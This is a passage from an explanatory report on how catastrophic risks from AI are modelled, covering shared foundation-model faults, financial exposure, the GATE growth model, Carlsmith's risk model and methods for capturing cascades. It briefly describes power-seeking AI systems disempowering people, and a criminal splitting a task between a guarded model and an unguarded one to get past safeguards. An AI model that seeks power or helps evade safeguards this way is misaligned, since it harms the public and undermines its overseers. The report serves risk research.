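Some diffuse harms arise because many products depend on the same AI model. Companies adapt a few large, general-purpose models, known as foundation models, to thousands of uses because reusing a model is much cheaper than training one. Kolt and colleagues warn that a minor defect in a foundation model can spread to every product that uses it. An attack that works on one model may also work on others with a similar design. The researchers expect more damage where AI is closely connected to other systems than where it runs in isolation.

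Ordinary software has already failed this way. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency services. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but the computers had already crashed. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

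This was a programming error, not an AI failure, and most of the affected organisations recovered within days. The incident shows that one component can stop many unrelated businesses at once, even if there is no attacker and the businesses do nothing unusual. An AI fault might last longer because it would be harder to notice than a crashed computer. A model that misreads one type of medical scan could go on doing so in hundreds of hospitals for months.

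Unlike gradual disempowerment, a shared fault has a first event, so a modeller can treat it as an ordinary common cause. The hard part is finding out who depends on what. A hospital may not know which AI model its software supplier uses, or that its backup supplier uses the same one.

### Models that are safe one at a time

Company safety policies mostly assess one AI model at a time. The first version of Anthropic's policy, published in 2023, defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that would not have happened without the model. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) objects that several models could each stay below the threshold for catastrophic risk but exceed it together.

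Small risks from separate models can add up to a large one. Suppose a regulator accepts a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe from any one model, and ten companies each release a model with a 0.8% chance. All ten comply, but if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 7.7% a year.

The models can also interact. A criminal might get a capable, well-guarded model to solve the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task, and have a weaker model without safeguards do the rest. A test of either model alone would show little danger.

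The definition also leaves a gap because it requires that the disaster would not have happened without the model. If two models could each have given a terrorist the same missing instructions, removing only one of them would not have prevented the disaster. Under a literal reading, neither model then counts as the cause, so a safety limit based on the definition becomes easier to meet as more companies build dangerous models.

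Indirect causes are another omission. Kasirzadeh's example is an AI arms race that makes a war between countries more likely. No AI model would have "directly caused" that war, and a developer could not test for it in a laboratory.

### Borrowing to build AI

AI could also contribute to a disaster by being less useful than investors hoped. The Bank of England warned in its December 2025 Financial Stability Report that companies were likely to rely more on debt to pay for AI infrastructure, so a sharp fall in AI share prices could also cause losses on loans.

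Some of the money goes in a circle, as when a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends it on the chipmaker's chips. Both then look healthier than they would if they had to find outside customers, and if one gets into trouble, the other loses an investment or a buyer. Much of the borrowing also depends on the same forecast, that AI will earn very large profits. A lender that has spread its money over a cloud company, a data centre builder and a power supplier may therefore lose on all three if the forecast is wrong, as Long-Term Capital Management lost on many seemingly separate bets at once.

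The warning is not a forecast of a crisis, and it includes no probability of one. A fall in technology shares would do much less harm if investors lost their own money than if banks and funds had borrowed to buy the shares. Even a severe financial crisis would be very unlikely to end civilisation.

Estimates of AI risk based on capability therefore leave out a financial risk. In the cyber models, less capable AI generally means less risk, but for someone who has lent money to build data centres, disappointing AI is the risk. A crash might also reduce some other dangers by slowing AI development, so nobody can simply add the financial risk to the rest.

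### An integrated assessment model for AI

The research institute Epoch AI has built a model of the whole AI economy. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, call it an integrated assessment model, the term climate economists use for models like DICE. They don't cite any climate model, and the resemblance comes from the standard growth theory underneath. As in DICE, an imaginary planner divides output between consumption and investment so as to maximise people's discounted well-being over time. The production equation is also similar:

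Output = A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

A is productivity and K is capital, as in DICE, and F is anything in fixed supply, such as land. T is the total work that people and AI systems do, and α and μ set how much K and F matter.

GATE runs in a loop. Investment pays for computer chips and for research that makes chips and software more efficient. More computing power lets companies train AI systems that can do a larger share of human tasks, and run more copies of them. This raises output, which funds more investment.

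The tasks depend on one another, as they do in building a house, so the ones AI cannot yet do hold back the rest. Let f be the share of tasks that AI can do. At one simple setting of the equation (ρ = −1), if AI labour is unlimited in those tasks and displaced workers stay unemployed, total work grows by a factor of

1/(1 − f)

This is the cascade formula with f in place of R. Automating half the tasks doubles the effective amount of work, automating 90% multiplies it by ten, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. GATE therefore contains a runaway process, but it leads only to growth.

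Epoch AI reported, as an early finding, that spending on computing power could exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times its level at the time. A later Epoch AI article put the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, roughly a fifth of world output, and concluded that the world might be investing far too little. It also acknowledged that no single integrated assessment model could capture every bottleneck. Economists disagree widely on such estimates, and AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found forecasts in which AI adds anything from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over the next decade.

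The $25 trillion is what an ideal planner would spend, and in GATE's basic version that planner knows exactly how AI will progress. An optional setting makes the planner uncertain, which reduces investment. But even then, AI always ends up doing every task in the simulation, so a user cannot simulate AI stalling halfway after the planner has spent $25 trillion.

GATE also cannot produce the kind of crisis the Bank of England worries about, because nobody in the model can default on a loan. The model has no separate companies or banks and, as Erdil and colleagues acknowledge, no interest rates or prices.

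### Can GATE show a catastrophe?

DICE at least has a damage function, although its economy keeps growing almost regardless of the damage. GATE has none for harm from AI. Its productivity is constant, so no disaster can lower it, and its capital shrinks only through normal wear. Excess heat from computers can limit how much computing the world does, but this only limits growth and doesn't destroy anything.

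The closest GATE comes to modeling disruption is a choice between two assumptions about workers whose tasks AI takes over. Either they all move smoothly to other tasks or they never work again. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that both are extremes and that the model omits retraining and temporary unemployment. Even the harsher option leaves out most of the social damage, because the planner's objective is based on the consumption of an average household. If output per person doubles while half the population loses its income, GATE records an improvement.

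For the same reason, GATE cannot represent gradual disempowerment, in which the economy stops working for people, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. The model's planner has no goal other than human consumption, so everything the economy produces is either consumed by people or invested to raise their consumption later.

Erdil and colleagues suggest using the model to simulate a legal limit on the size of AI training runs. Because AI never causes harm in the model, such a limit can only make the basic version's planner worse off, however dangerous the forbidden AI would have been. That result would follow from the model's structure, so it would not be evidence against the limit.

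None of this makes GATE a bad growth model. Its builders list many limitations, mostly about economics and engineering, and don't present it as a model of risk. Another growth study, from the think tank RAND, is more explicit about assuming that AI is safe and aligned. It makes this assumption in its scenario of fully autonomous AI, where annual growth averages 3.8 percentage points more than in a scenario where AI remains a tool. RAND calls the result an upper bound on the economic benefit, and readers should probably treat GATE's forecasts as upper bounds too.

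Carlsmith's model starts with a catastrophe and works out what would have to happen first. It has no growth path for the world to return to, but it does allow for recovery. Carlsmith gives only a 40% chance that AI systems which have done over $1 trillion of damage go on to disempower nearly everyone. The remaining 60% covers cases in which people regain control or the damage stops short of that. The 40% is a guess, but a reader who thinks it is too low can change it, whereas a user of GATE has no such number to change.

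Carlsmith's model does not include the economy, so it cannot show how lost wages or failing lenders would affect the chance of recovery. It also covers only catastrophes caused by AI systems that seek power. If people slowly gave up their influence to AI systems that never sought power, the fourth premise would be false and the model would not count the outcome as a catastrophe.

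## What can be done to make a risk model show cascades?

The repairs differ in how long they take and how much evidence supports them. A modeller can add a leak term in a minute, but simulating how criminals and defenders react to each other may take years. Engineers and weather forecasters have used some of the repairs for decades, while others have almost no track record.

### Repairs for particular faults

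If a model understates extreme losses, the modeller can estimate those losses separately, using only the worst cases. Dutch engineers did something similar after the North Sea flood of 1953, which killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. They extrapolated from less than a century of high-water records and designed the sea defences of the most populous provinces for a water level expected about once in 10,000 years. The defences have held, though no storm since has come close to that level. AI risk modellers lack both the long record and the slowly changing process that this method needs.

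A modeller can account for missing scenarios with a leak term based on how often past incidents took a route that nobody had listed. If 30 of the last 100 did, the unlisted routes carry three-sevenths as much risk as the listed ones, so a listed total of 0.6% a year implies a leak term of about 0.26%. This takes little work, but ordinary incidents may have different causes from a catastrophe. It is also hard to tell whether leak terms have ever improved a decision, because nobody can observe a disaster that was prevented.

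A modeller can represent linked factors with a shared parent node, a box in a Bayesian network with arrows to several others. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI system is better than its tests suggest, and that this would raise the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the success rate by 50% each. With a parent node, the model shows a 20% chance that damage is 3.4 times the estimate. If each factor instead has an independent 20% chance of being 50% higher, the chance that all three are higher falls to 0.8%. For ten factors, a parent node needs about 11 numbers, while a copula needs 45 correlations.

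Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, stresses that floods and earthquakes need this kind of explicit treatment because they strike every component at once. In 1990 she and Paul Fischbeck modelled a small cascade on the space shuttle, in which losing one heat-shield tile could lead to the loss of its neighbours. They found that about 15% of the tiles accounted for about 85% of the risk, and that some of the most critical tiles were not in the hottest places. This showed NASA where to concentrate its inspections. But in 2003 a piece of foam broke a wing panel, rather than a tile, in the heat shield of the shuttle Columbia, and the crew of seven died.

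Missing feedback is the fault that takes the most work to repair. A Bayesian network can't contain a loop, but a modeller can copy it for each month, so that attacks in January affect defences in February, which affect attacks in March. Jackson and colleagues also mention agent-based models, which simulate many individual attackers and defenders. Both methods need numbers for how strongly people react. Epidemiologists can correct such numbers as new cases come in. FRIDA's developers could not, and the loan feedback in their climate model ended up accounting for whatever slow growth nothing else explained. A model without feedback in effect sets R to zero, so replacing that zero with a guess improves the model only if the guess is closer to the true value.

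### Several models instead of one

Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop where 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance came close to agreeing that the field needs several models with different structures. One way to combine them is Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models that have predicted better. In weather forecasting it has produced well-calibrated probabilities and narrower ranges than the raw set of forecasts.

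Modellers of catastrophes can't update the weights on their models every day, as weather forecasters can. Suppose one model puts the yearly chance of a disaster at one in a million and another puts it at one in 100. With equal weights, the average is about one in 200. After ten years without a disaster, the weight on the pessimistic model has fallen only from 50% to 47%, so the average still depends almost entirely on the weights the modeller started with.

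Jackson and colleagues point out that models can disagree about total damage and still rank defences in the same order, and a decision may require only the ranking. This is the best practical argument for using several models. But the agreement means little if every model leaves out the same thing, as two climate models with similar carbon prices may do.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

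All the models may also share a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk *if the calculation is sound*. (The journal version appeared in 2010.) The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a model puts the risk at one in a million. You think there is a 1% chance that the model has a serious flaw, and that the risk would be 1% if it did. Then

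0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000, a hundred times the model's figure. Nearly all of this comes from the second term. If the model had said one in a billion, the answer would hardly change, so refining its estimate is a waste of time unless the work also makes a flaw less likely.

The table shows the result for other values, with the model's figure still at one in a million.

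| Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed: 0.1% | Risk if flawed: 1% | Risk if flawed: 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 90,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 90,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

The results range so widely that the formula is better at discrediting a very low number than at replacing it.

Error rates in other fields give a rough idea of how likely a risk analysis is to be flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Many flawed papers never get retracted, so the true rate of serious errors is probably higher. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though a patient's life may depend on them. Longer arguments are more likely to contain an error. A safety analysis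 for the RHIC, an American particle collider, needed about 30 steps to conclude that the chance of destroying the Earth was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

The safety case for the RHIC had a flaw. Physicists had argued that the collider was safe because cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and the Earth is still here. But people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, however rare such planets were. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. They corrected for the flaw and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

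*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests a one-in-10 or one-in-100 chance that the safety assessment for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the RHIC's larger successor in Geneva, is wrong, and treats this chance as most of the upper limit on the risk. That limit is extremely loose, because a flaw in a safety argument does not make the thing itself dangerous. If an engineer makes an arithmetic mistake in a bridge's safety report, the bridge will probably still stand.

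The risk if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that they have very little idea what it is for the LHC. A sensible starting point is the risk you would estimate without the argument. For example, commercial nuclear reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years with about five serious meltdowns, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. If a designer promises an annual risk of one in a million and you think there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong, you could multiply the historical rate by 10% and get about one in 40,000. No such record exists for colliders or advanced AI.

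*Epistemics (Part 10)*, on the blog Reflective Altruism, criticises people who assign a "non-negligible" probability to an implausible disaster without much new evidence, then rely on the enormous stakes to make their case. This is a fair criticism of how people estimate the second term. It is a very strong claim that the LHC has a 1% chance of destroying the Earth if its safety report contains a mistake, even though 1% sounds modest. Ord and colleagues respond to a related worry, that their method would forbid even dropping a pencil, by saying that where no plausible mechanism exists, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world. So you need at least a plausible mechanism for the disaster before you can usefully apply the formula.

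The correction matters much less when a model's risk estimate is already high. If there is a 20% chance that Carlsmith's 5% estimate rests on a flawed argument, and the risk would be 10% in that case, the total rises only to 6%. A company that claims a one in a million chance of losing control of its AI would need much stronger evidence that its argument is sound.

Using several independent arguments for a conclusion can reduce the chance that a flaw undermines it. Physicists gave three reasons why black holes from the LHC would be harmless. The black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have left similar ones inside the Earth without harming it. If both arguments failed, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument independently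 has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a million. But if 5% of the flaws come from a cause shared by all three, such as a mistake about gravity, that chance rises to about one in 2,000.

### Starting from ruin

A reverse stress test starts with a loss and works back to what could cause it, whereas an ordinary stress test calculates the loss from a given scenario. The PRA Rulebook's *Reverse Stress Testing* chapter requires British banks to find circumstances that would make their business plan unviable, assess how likely these are, and act if the risk is unacceptable. Guidance in the Rulebook suggests that banks consider the failure of a major trading partner, which adds at least one link of a cascade to the test.

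The leveraged fund from the chapter on banks has leverage of 25, so a 4% fall in the value of its assets wipes out its own money. An analyst who ignores forced selling will look for events that could cause a 4% fall. But when many similar funds sell together, each initial fall grows to 3.6 times its size, so an initial fall of about 1.1% is enough. A reverse stress test therefore has to include the feedback from forced selling too, or the analyst will look for disasters much larger than needed to wipe out the fund.

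Real tests have a similar problem. In ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), 110 banks each invented a geopolitical crisis that would cut their main capital ratio by at least three percentage points, slightly more than in a typical past crisis. Some banks needed far more severe shocks than others to lose that much. ECB Banking Supervision notes that such a bank may be safe, or its model may not respond enough to shocks.

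The most useful finding about cascades came from comparing the banks' rescue plans. Many banks planned the same kinds of action, which may work less well if they all act at once. The supervisor could discover this only because it had the tests from all 110 banks.

A regulator could use the method for AI without estimating any attack's probability. It might start with every hospital in a region losing access to patient records for two weeks, and ask what could cause that. Anyone trying to answer would soon want to know whether the hospitals share a software supplier. The method still depends on people's imagination, though, and finding a possible chain of events doesn't show that it's likely.

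### Margins and limits

Touzet and colleagues studied nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probabilities with requirements that apply regardless of the estimated probability. A safety margin is the simplest such requirement. In Paté-Cornell's terms, a system fails when the load on it exceeds its capacity, so engineers build in more capacity than they expect to need.

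How much a safety margin helps depends on how quickly larger loads become less likely. Suppose a structure can withstand a load two standard deviations above average. If loads follow a bell curve, strengthening it to withstand four standard deviations makes an overload about 700 times less likely. But if large loads follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.2, doubling the capacity makes an overload only 2.3 times less likely.

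A limit on exposure works better against fat tails because it caps the loss directly. International rules generally limit a bank's exposure to any one borrower to 25% of its core capital. In the earlier three-bank example, bank C had capital of $5 million and had lent bank B $46 million. Under the limit it could have lent B only $1.25 million, and would have survived B's failure even if B repaid nothing. Nobody has to estimate B's chance of failing. The drawback is that C has to find dozens of other borrowers, and the limit won't help if those borrowers all own the same kind of mortgages.

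Fixed guarantees are harder to get for AI. Engineers can design a valve to close when the power fails, but AI developers train their systems instead of specifying each part, so they can't guarantee what a system will do. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research into AI that can be proven safe. People can limit what a system can reach, such as by keeping it off a power grid's controls, without waiting for that research.

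### "Planetary Solvency"

British actuaries, who help keep insurers and pension funds from running out of money, have proposed managing the climate the same way. *Planetary Solvency* (Trust, Saye and colleagues, 2025), written for the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA) and the University of Exeter, compares the Earth to a pension fund. A pension fund is solvent as long as it can keep paying pensions, and the Earth is solvent as long as it can keep supplying the food, water and tolerable climate that people depend on.

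Trust and colleagues' method starts by identifying outcomes society wants to avoid, such as crossing climate tipping points or mass displacement. Governments would set a limit on how much of each risk to accept, and an independent body would report every year on whether the world was within those limits. The body would rate each risk by likelihood and severity, include links between risks, and use expert judgement where data are lacking. In an illustrative version, Trust and colleagues rate warming of more than 2 °C by 2050 as "catastrophic" and highly likely. These ratings are their own views, and they did no new scientific research to produce them.

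The report compares carbon budgets with insurance rules. European insurers must hold enough capital to keep their chance of failing in any year to 0.5%, while the carbon budgets that governments use often give only a 50% chance of staying within the chosen temperature limit. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the first figure covers a single year and the second covers many decades. An insurer with a 0.5% chance of failing each year has a 31% chance of failing within 75 years. Missing a temperature target is also not the same as ruin. Still, it is worth asking why society accepts so much more risk with the climate than with its insurers.

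Trust and colleagues recommend starting from the highest estimate of economic loss and lowering it when evidence shows that it is too high. This puts the burden of proof on anyone arguing for a lower estimate, as Weitzman wanted. But the highest of many estimates is often the one with the largest error. Trust and colleagues discuss at length an estimate from the *Nature* study that its authors later retracted, partly because of the Uzbek data.

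The IFoA's summary of *Planetary Solvency* leads with a warning that the world "could face a 50% loss in GDP between 2070 and 2090". That figure comes from an earlier paper that used a technique based on reverse stress testing. A reverse stress test assumes ruin and looks for its causes, so it is a poor way to estimate when the loss might happen. The IFoA's follow-up report, *Tipping into the wild unknown* (2026), warns of disruption from biodiversity loss, climate shocks and geopolitical conflict.

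### Should experts estimate the steps or the total?

Every fix that adds a number to a risk model needs someone to supply that number. Paté-Cornell advises using experts only on the parts of a problem where they have real experience. This favours narrow questions, because a specialist may have watched hundreds of intruders move through company networks, but nobody has experience of next year's total damage from AI-assisted crime.

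Krys, of SaferAI, also cited studies from 1988 to 1996 in which people made better estimates when a question was split into parts, though he accepted that the studies may not apply to AI. Roger thought the comparison with nuclear power made the AI models look better than they are. Much of the useful information about a reactor is in how its parts fit together, which engineers know from the design. In a cyber model, Roger expects most of the uncertainty to be about how the parts fit together.

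Krys worried that a broad question leaves experts with different attacks in mind, but that variety could help, because together the experts might cover more of the possible attacks than any one scenario does. Krys had no good answer to this objection, and SaferAI had not tested whether the variety helps.

A researcher could run a test on common crimes by asking half of a group of experts to estimate next year's total ransomware losses and the other half to estimate each step leading to those losses, then comparing both answers with the actual losses. There will be no outcome to compare for catastrophes, but if the direct estimate is three times the product of the step estimates, the modeller knows to look for a missing route or a feedback.

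### The case against more detail

Some of the workshop's participants doubted that more complex models were worth building with the available data. Detail can make a model seem more accurate than it is, and Jackson and colleagues repeat the worry that including a badly estimated link may be worse than leaving it out.

Suppose a model multiplies five inputs, and each is typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 4.7. With ten such inputs, it is typically wrong by a factor of nine. Readers who see ten carefully documented inputs will probably trust the answer more, even though its typical error is larger.

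The counterargument, as with correlations, is that leaving out a link amounts to setting it to zero, which hides the uncertainty without removing it. Paté-Cornell makes a similar point about rare disasters. Analysts sometimes justify ignoring one by saying afterwards that it was too unlikely to consider. She thinks anyone who leaves out a rare but grave event should at least say so beforehand.

A modeller can often tell whether a missing link needs to be included by trying a few plausible values for it. If the recommended defence stays the same, the simple model is good enough for that decision. If it changes, the link matters too much to omit, and the modeller should publish the results for the whole range of values instead of choosing one.

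### What the workshop wanted done first

Jackson and colleagues set out to organise the open questions rather than answer them. Nobody yet knows which kinds of diagram suit which risks, and teams that choose different kinds will struggle to compare results. Participants thought many current models give only a lower bound on risk, because they include a fraction of the possible scenarios. A lower bound can help to rank defences, but a regulator needs an upper bound to judge whether a system is safe enough.

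Validation is the hardest problem, because you can't show that a model of catastrophes is accurate until catastrophes happen, and the model is meant to prevent them. The workshop's partial solution is to test parts of the model separately. Researchers already run trials in which novices attempt hacking tasks with an AI system's help, and a modeller could compare the measured improvement with what the experts had estimated. But as criminals adopt AI, it becomes harder to find out how much damage they would do without it.

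The participants also wanted modellers to keep a register of assumptions, with the evidence for each, and to update a model when a new AI system or kind of attack undermines one of its assumptions. Research priorities include benchmarks for particular scenarios, ways to measure how much of the total risk a set of models covers, and tests of whether good general forecasters or simulated experts can replace scarce specialists. Using language models as experts is circular, because they resemble the systems that may cause the harm.

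Most of the recommendations concern institutions. Jackson and colleagues want evaluators to be independent, and they don't want any organisation to both advise and audit the same developer. They want the public to see less detail than trusted technical bodies do, because a detailed attack model could also serve as instructions for an attack. They also want legal protection for people who report a danger in good faith before it has been fixed. One precedent is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers so that they don't have to report directly to the regulator. Another is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which draws on many independent models, though participants noted that governments had pushed it towards cautious conclusions.

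The authors include people who built SaferAI's models, the Bayesian network for setting limits and the method that uses broad bands, so they unsurprisingly want the work to continue. Their top priority, ahead of a better equation, is to set up arrangements under which people can build, check and revise models repeatedly, even while most of the technical questions remain open. Participants worried about whether anyone would pay for this, since they considered both risk modelling and AI testing under-resourced already.
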